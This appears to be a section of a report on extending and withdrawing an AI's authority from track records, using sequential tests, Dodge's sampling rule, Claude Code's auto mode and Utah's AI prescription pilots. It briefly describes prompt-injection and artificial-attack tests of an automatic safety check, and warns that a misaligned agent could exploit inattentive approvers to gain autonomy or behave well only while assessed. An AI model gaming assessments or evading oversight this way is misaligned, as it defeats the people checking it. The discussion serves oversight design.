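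A run without errors can't show whether errors come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when tests may be linked, seeing some failures can eventually allow more confidence than seeing none. This is probably because scattered failures show that the results aren't all linked.

Solozobov says the outcomes of insurance claims can take months to years to emerge. If half of all wrong payments come to light within a year, a year-old record with no known errors has the same weakness as a record checked by a reviewer who catches half of them. The insurer could estimate the missing outcomes from the AI's confidence scores, but Solozobov warns that this tends to overstate performance when the relation between claims and right answers has changed, which is when the insurer most needs an accurate figure.

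Ruling out rare, severe losses takes a far longer record. Suppose one kind of mistake would cost €1 million. After 3,000 claims without it, by the rule of three, its chance could still be as high as 0.1% per claim, an expected loss of €1,000 per claim. To bring that down to the €10 cost of a review, the insurer would need 300,000 claims without such a mistake, which is 30 months of all its claims. No record, however long, can rule out an adversary who behaves normally until the assessment ends, as Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

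### Looking at the results as they arrive

The 95% limit is valid for a single check after a number of decisions chosen in advance. Managers usually check every month and stop when the results look good. Suppose the AI's true error rate is exactly 1%, and the insurer will accept that the rate is below 1% if the first 299 decisions contain no errors. If they contain any, the insurer continues to 473 decisions and allows one error in total, and if the AI fails again, to 628 and allows two. Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing this AI, but the three together have a 9% chance, and every further check increases it.

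A sequential test allows the insurer to look after every decision. It compares two error rates, one that the insurer hopes for (here 0.5%) and one that it wants to rule out (2%). The evidence score starts at 1. Each result multiplies it by the probability of that result at 0.5%, divided by its probability at 2%:

- a correct decision multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015
- an error multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25

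When the score reaches 20, the insurer can conclude that the error rate is below 2%.

| Results so far | Evidence score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 100 correct | 4.6 |
| Then one error | 1.1 |
| Then 100 correct | 5.2 |
| Then 89 more correct | 20.2 |

The test works because an AI that errs at least 2% of the time doesn't raise the score on average. At an error rate of exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. Singh's proof holds as long as the chance of error, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or above 2%, even if the decisions aren't independent.

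Without any errors, the score reaches 20 after 198 decisions. A single test with a fixed number of decisions would need 149, so being able to look at the results at any time requires 49 extra checks. Each error adds about 91 more. An AI with a true error rate of up to about 1.1% will eventually pass, though near that rate it may take a very long time.

Simpler methods can be much weaker. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple formula for a confidence interval that stays valid however often the results are checked. After 300 flawless decisions, its upper limit on the error rate is still 16%, because the formula doesn't take advantage of how rare errors are.

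To detect an AI that is getting worse, the insurer can run a test in the opposite direction. If an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is not, each error multiplies the score by 3 and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.97/0.99. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20, which takes three errors in a row at the start but nine after 300 correct decisions. Because a long good record delays the alarm, the insurer should start a new test every month alongside the old ones. More tests produce more false alarms, so the insurer has to set the alarm level for all of them together.

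Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, tested monitors of this kind on US mortgages, where a model predicts which borrowers will repay early. Each month, one of them starts a new confidence range for the strength of the link between the model's scores and early repayment, and it signals when the ranges no longer overlap. False alarms should come at least 20 months apart on average. In April 2018, the monitor signalled a weaker link for a model that Xu had stopped updating after 2015.

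Monthly figures can be misleading. For a model that Xu retrained every year, 78% of the month-to-month variance in a common measure of ranking accuracy would have occurred even if the link had not changed. A manager who reacted to every bad month would mostly be reacting to chance and changes in the mix of loans.

### Proof from past operation

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits decades ago. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what flawless testing could show about such a requirement. With a constant failure rate and a prior that represents ignorance, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ flawless hours is

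t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without a failure has a one-half chance of running that long again without one, as with the insurer's next 300 claims. To have the same chance of running a billion more hours without a failure, it would first have to complete a billion hours of testing without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, and the rare ones take much longer to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the insurer shouldn't count a supplier's fix as an improvement until the insurer has tested the repaired version.

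Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. They found an exception for systems that rarely have to act but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough.

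The insurer's AI is closer to this exception than to an aircraft, because it can process thousands of old claims overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so doubts about whatever judges the answers matter more. They add that the numerical limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it, although their earlier paper is commonly read as setting one limit for all software.

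### Building confidence in stages

A more modest goal is to show that a system is safe enough for the next period of use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how long that period can be. Their method starts with a probability P that the system has no relevant fault, and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

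Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period without a failure. The chance of surviving a further period k times as long is then

(P + (1 − P)x^(1 + k)) / (P + (1 − P)x).

The method uses the value of x that makes this chance smallest. It could suit the simple gateway that checks each payment against the adjuster's approval, but not a claims AI that is wrong on 2% of cases, because that AI has faults. The table applies the published results to a gateway that has handled 10,000 payments correctly.

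| Prior confidence that the gateway has no fault | Further payments with 95% confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 82% | 10,000 |
| 92% | 50,000 |
| 93% | 100,000 |

Most of the confidence in the last two rows was there before the first payment. The record helps more in the first row, where it turns a 50% belief into 95% confidence, but only for a short period.

A good record supports a shorter period of future use if use is growing. With 92% prior confidence and constant use, one good year supports the next five. If the number of payments per month grows steadily from zero, the same record supports only about 17 more months, because the gateway will process the 50,000 payments sooner.

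The method assumes that the software and the way people use it don't change, or that any change demonstrably does no harm. It also has no way to recover after a failure. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for systems that should never fail in early use, but an insurer can't use their method to decide what to do after the AI's first wrong refusal. The sequential test is better for that decision because it allows for some errors.

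### The case for relying on a track record

A track record measures the result the insurer cares about, on the insurer's own claims, and can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. The insurer doesn't have to understand how the AI works or believe its explanations. For ordinary error rates, the evidence is also practical to collect, since one month's random sample can be enough to show that the AI is wrong on fewer than 1% of claims.

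A good track record is especially valuable when an assessment made beforehand might be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, while the other 10% have one on one flight in 100. A passenger on a new model would then face about a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident, nearly all of it because the certification might be wrong.

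After 500 flights without an accident, the model is very unlikely to be a bad one. A bad model would have had only a 0.7% chance of getting this far. The estimated risk on the next flight is now about 1 in 135,000, more than a hundred times lower than before the first flight, although 500 flights are too few to demonstrate an accident rate of one in 10 million directly.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certifying a new aircraft type doesn't require proof that it will be safe for its whole lifetime. Test flights and other assurance need only support the first six months of operation with a small fleet. Safe operation during that period then helps to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

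This reasoning depends on bad systems failing soon enough for people to notice. If the bad airliners had an accident once in 100,000 flights, 500 safe flights would leave the chance of having a bad one at almost 10%. Likewise, the insurer's 300 correct decisions are good evidence that the AI can handle ordinary claims, but an AI that makes the €1 million mistake once in 100,000 claims would almost certainly have produced the same record.

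## Extending and withdrawing the AI's authority

Staged authority means widening or narrowing what the AI may do alone according to stated evidence. For example, a record of 300 correct decisions could justify letting an insurer's AI pay small claims alone while a person still approves the large ones. Before each extension, the insurer writes down what evidence is required, who signs off, which claims the extension covers and what would reverse it.

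### From an unseen trial to sampled checks

Suppose the insurer starts with windscreen claims of up to €1,000. At first, handlers decide every claim as before, and software stores the AI's recommendations where they can't see them. This saves no labour, but it keeps the handlers from anchoring on the AI's answers, so a disagreement suggests that either the handler or the AI is wrong. An adjuster who settles the disagreements and checks a random sample of the agreements can estimate both the handlers' error rate and the AI's. The insurer needs both rates because the AI's mistakes matter only in comparison with those the handlers already make.

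Next, the AI advises. The handler sees its recommendation but still decides the claim and enters the payment. When the AI acts with approval, it prepares the payment, and the handler releases, changes or stops it. When it acts with sampling, the payment goes out at once, and people check a random share of the claims.

| Step | Evidence required | Who signs | Scope | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
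| Run unseen | Good results on old claims | Head of claims handling | All windscreen claims, with no effect on customers | Nothing to reverse |
| Advise | A sequential test rules out an error rate of 2% | Claims director | Windscreen claims up to €1,000 | Handlers decide worse with the advice than without it |
| Act with approval | Handlers catch at least 75% of planted errors | Claims director | The same claims | The detection rate falls below 75% |
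| Act with sampling | The error rate, corrected for missed errors, is below 1% | Claims director and risk officer | Payments only; refusals still need approval | An error in a checked claim |

The last step needs a second signature because the claims director's budget benefits from fewer reviews. If the supplier changes the model, the new version should run alongside the old one, with its outputs hidden, before replacing it.

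The insurer shouldn't take the last step just because handlers approve nearly everything, which is why the table asks for planted errors.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies AI agents by the user's role. The last column applies the paper's levels to the insurer.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | At the insurer |
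|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and call on the agent for help | The handler decides the claim and has the AI look up the policy wording |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the tasks and take over the agent's work at any time | The handler assesses the damage while the AI checks the cover |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback and pause the agent, but not take over | The AI works through the claim and asks which repair estimate is realistic |
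| 4 | Approver | Resolve problems and sign off consequential actions | The AI prepares the payment and the handler releases it |
| 5 | Observer | Read the log and switch the agent off | The AI pays, and the handler can only halt all payments |

Acting with approval corresponds to level 4. Acting with sampling is closest to level 5, although the insurer can still correct individual payments. Running unseen has no level, because the AI isn't yet doing anything for a user.

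Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. An insurer can therefore keep a very accurate AI at level 4. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer has to renew the certificate if any of these change, which is a sensible rule for the insurer too.

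To get a certificate, the developer has to demonstrate that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher, which would not show that the agent makes good decisions. With a level 4 certificate, the insurer would know that the AI asks before it pays, but not how often it asks to pay the wrong claim.

The proposed test also fits the argument poorly, because it mostly measures how much help an agent needs. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement until it succeeded often enough. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5, so a capable agent built to ask for approval could get the highest rating.

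Feng and colleagues warn that users at level 4 may stop paying attention, and that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with the user's, could exploit this to gain more autonomy. An organisation that extends authority based on past approvals would make this easier.

### Dodge's rule for checking less

In 1943, Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published an exact rule for reducing and restoring inspection on a production line. Applied to an AI's decisions, it works as follows:

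1. Check every decision until i in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random fraction f.
3. At the first error, go back to checking every decision.

The checker corrects every error found. Let p be the AI's error rate and q = 1 − p its accuracy. The average number of decisions in a period of full checking is

u = (1 − qⁱ) / (pqⁱ).

Sampling ends when a decision is both wrong and in the sample. The chance of this is fp for each decision, so a period of sampling lasts v = 1/(fp) decisions on average. The share of all decisions that people check is therefore

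F = (u + fv) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)qⁱ),

and the share of all decisions that are wrong and get through is p(1 − F).

With i = 100, f = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, full checking lasts about 173 decisions and sampling lasts about 1,000, of which people check 100. They therefore check 273 of every 1,173 decisions, or 23%, and 0.77% of all decisions are errors that go uncaught. At an error rate of 5%, full checking lasts about 3,358 decisions because runs of 100 correct decisions are rare, and sampling lasts only 200. People check 95% of the decisions, and 0.25% are errors that go uncaught.

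A worse AI can thus let fewer errors through, because people end up checking almost all its decisions. The worst case is an AI with an error rate of about 2.1%, where almost 1.1% of all decisions are errors that get through. An insurer that follows the rule can rely on this 1.1% limit without knowing how accurate its AI is. The protection comes mainly from the return to full checking. By the rule of three, 100 correct decisions show only that the error rate is probably below 3%.

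The rule limits errors, but it isn't always the cheapest way to review. If the insurer applied it to all 10,000 claims at an error rate of 2%, people would check 46% of them for about €45,600, and the remaining errors would cost about €43,500. The total of €89,100 is more than the €80,000 that errors would cost without review, because each random check costs €10 but prevents an average loss of only €8. The rule makes more sense where mistakes are more expensive, or where the error rate could rise without warning.

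Sampling also delays the response to errors. With f = 0.1, the first error to fall into the sample is on average the tenth, so nine get through. Ten errors take about 200 decisions to occur at an error rate of 5%, and about 20 at 50%.

### When the checkers miss errors

Dodge's limit assumes that checkers catch every error they see. If they catch only a share d of those errors, the run of correct decisions becomes a run with no caught errors, so (1 − dp)ⁱ replaces qⁱ in the formula for F. The share of decisions that are wrong and not caught becomes p(1 − dF).

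| AI's error rate | Checked, d = 1 | Pass wrong, d = 1 | Checked, d = 0.75 | Pass wrong, d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% | 14% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 19% | 0.86% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 33% | 1.50% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 84% | 1.87% |
| 10% | almost 100% | under 0.01% | almost 100% | 2.53% |

The 1.1% limit no longer holds if checkers catch only three quarters of the errors, because at high error rates people check nearly everything and a quarter of the errors still get through. A checker who noticed no errors would always record 100 correct decisions in a row, and the insurer would then relax its checks. An insurer that uses Dodge's rule therefore has to keep measuring d with planted test cases.

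The limit also assumes a steady error rate. Suppose fraudsters could tell when the insurer was sampling, sent false claims only then, and the AI accepted them all. Each cycle would have 100 correct decisions and, on average, ten wrong ones, nine of them unnoticed. About 8% of all decisions would be unnoticed errors, so the insurer should keep the timing of its checks secret.

### How Claude Code's authority grew

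Anthropic took several steps to let Claude Code do more without asking. In auto mode, the automatic two-stage check replaces most requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the mode as a research preview that customers could switch on, and recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't affect anything important.

| Release | Who was affected | Default |
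|---|---|---|
| Research preview | Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow | Off |
| 14 August 2026 | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | On, unless the user had set another default |
| Late October 2026 | New sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans | On |

Enterprise customers had to choose auto mode themselves in August, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic promised to email them before making it their default.

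Anthropic's evidence included two outside tests and the experiment in which 1,053 testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some of the attacks from Anthropic. Among these, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that Anthropic hadn't just patched the examples Apollo had shown it.

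The other test is less informative about auto mode. Trajectory Labs hid instructions in material the agent read. It ran 72 of these attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models. Repeating an attack also reveals little about new ones. By the rule of three, after 72 failed attacks, the success rate for similar new attacks could still be about 4%.

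Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even at the user's request. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to take one of these actions. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

Within a session, repeated blocks return the agent to manual approval, and users can switch back at any time. The announcement doesn't give an error rate at which Anthropic would make manual approval the default again for everyone. The figures Anthropic published in August all come from Claude Code. An agent that handles email or office documents can do different kinds of damage, so the extension to other apps in October needed evidence from those apps.

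### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing staged authority in medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that companies can try out AI under supervision. In January 2026, it began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI may not prescribe controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one.

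The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases. Physicians first approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then review each one afterwards, and finally review a monthly sample. The state has since authorised similar pilots for Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla, which prescribes acne treatment to new patients. The office has published Legion's conditions, and *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) reports Nolla's.

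| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves every case | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Agreement required | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95%, and no serious adverse events |

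Nolla also needs the state's written approval for each move, which makes it clear who is responsible.

The small number of cases limits what these thresholds can show. Legion's AI passes if physicians disagree with it on four of the first 250 requests, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3.6%. If they disagree with Nolla's AI on five of 100, the true rate could be about 10%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be up to 3%, by the rule of three.

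Doctronic's early agreement rate also depends on how agreement is defined. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

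The second reviews could only raise the agreement rate, because they didn't cover the 91% of cases that the first physician had approved. A dangerous renewal that the first physician approved would still count as an agreement. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has started an independent evaluation. When the AI declined to renew, physicians considered it too cautious in 31% of cases. Excess caution is inconvenient for patients but safer than renewing a prescription when the AI should have declined.

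Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% standard, but that standard may be too strict for a broad list of drugs. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. If two competent physicians agree on only about nine cases in ten, a 98% threshold would exclude many physicians too. The state could instead have a panel establish the right answer in a sample of cases and count errors.

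The dispute over who should sign came after the pilot had started. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. The strength of that argument depends on how many wrong renewals the physicians catch. The agreement rates don't show this, but planting known errors among the renewals they review could.

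Utah has been cautious about extending Doctronic's authority. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and the state had removed one drug from the list. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, so someone has to decide whether to continue. Either the state or Doctronic can end it at any time, for any reason.

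Authority can still spread from one pilot to the next. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello warns that agreeing to one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first envisioned. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots by October. Each pilot can be a deliberate decision, but Doctronic's results on renewals provide little evidence about performance on Nolla's task, because a physician had already chosen the drug that Doctronic's AI renews.

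### Planned reductions and drift

An organisation can also reduce its checks without deciding to. Imagine two insurers where reviewers read only one windscreen claim in ten. At the first, the claims director authorised the reduction, software picks the claims to review at random, and full checking resumes after an error. At the second, the rules still require reviewers to read every claim, but the number of claims has grown and reviewers approve most of them unread.

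The second insurer began checking less without anyone deciding to, so no one set a condition for checking more. Its reviewers probably read the claims that look odd or arrive early in the day, so their results can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Its audit trail shows an approval for every claim, which makes its checks look ten times as thorough as they are.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, warned in June 2026 that human oversight of AI can weaken through the normalisation of deviance. The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* describes how this happens. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. In Brandwine's example, a new nurse in a hospital emergency department responds to every alarm, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones, and eventually a real emergency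 goes unanswered. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start out doing a good job and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

This is an experienced engineer's judgment rather than a measurement, but a calculation shows why shortcuts persist. Suppose the AI makes the €1 million mistake once in 100,000 claims. If reviewers stop looking for it, the insurer has a 55% chance of processing six months of claims, or 60,000, without one. The team would then have six months of apparent proof that the check was unnecessary.

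Claude Code users show a similar pattern. In June 2026, half of active command-line users already had rules that skip some approvals, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as letting it do anything. Auto mode, which is meant to reduce human approvals, ignores such broad rules and sends those commands through the automatic check, so these users can have more commands checked than before.

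Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity in the activity logs, and the person who deploys it remains responsible for what it does, even without approving each step. Amazon also limits what each agent may do and prohibits certain destructive actions. These limits can prevent harm, but someone still has to check a sample of what the agents did, because making a person responsible for errors doesn't reveal them.

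The insurer can detect drift by comparing its written rules with its logs every quarter. If the rules require a full check but the typical file is open for 40 seconds, the insurer has to either enforce the rule or replace it with a smaller check that people will do. It can also give every reduction in checking an end date, after which full checking returns unless someone signs to extend the reduction.

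### Keeping enough people to go back

Withdrawing authority from the AI increases the work people must do. If the insurer applies Dodge's rule to all 10,000 claims, an error rate of 1% requires about 2,330 checks a month, enough work for fewer than four full-time reviewers. If the error rate rises to 5%, reviewers must make about 9,490 checks a month, which requires nearly fifteen of them.

An insurer that has kept only four reviewers can check 2,560 claims a month. The other 6,930 or so that the rule selects have to wait or go through unchecked. If they go through, about 370 errors go uncaught each month instead of 25. The rule therefore works while the AI is accurate but fails when its accuracy drops, which is when the insurer most needs the checks.

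According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after failures that cost it orders and revenue. The Last Week in AWS commentary *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* objects that mandatory reviews of AI-generated changes require the people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

The insurer can train handlers from other departments to step in as reviewers, so it doesn't need to keep eleven reviewers idle. Reviewing claims for one day each month would keep these handlers in practice. The insurer can also run Dodge's rule separately for each type of claim. If the AI starts making errors on a type with 600 claims a month, checking all of them takes 150 hours, or about one full-time reviewer. But a bad model update could affect every type at once, so the insurer should also keep the previous version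 of the model ready to use.

Utah may find it harder to cancel the pilot in its later phases. While physicians approve every renewal, the state can cancel without much disruption because physicians are already doing the work. If patients come to depend on renewals when physicians review only a sample, cancelling would send those patients back to ordinary practices. According to Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.
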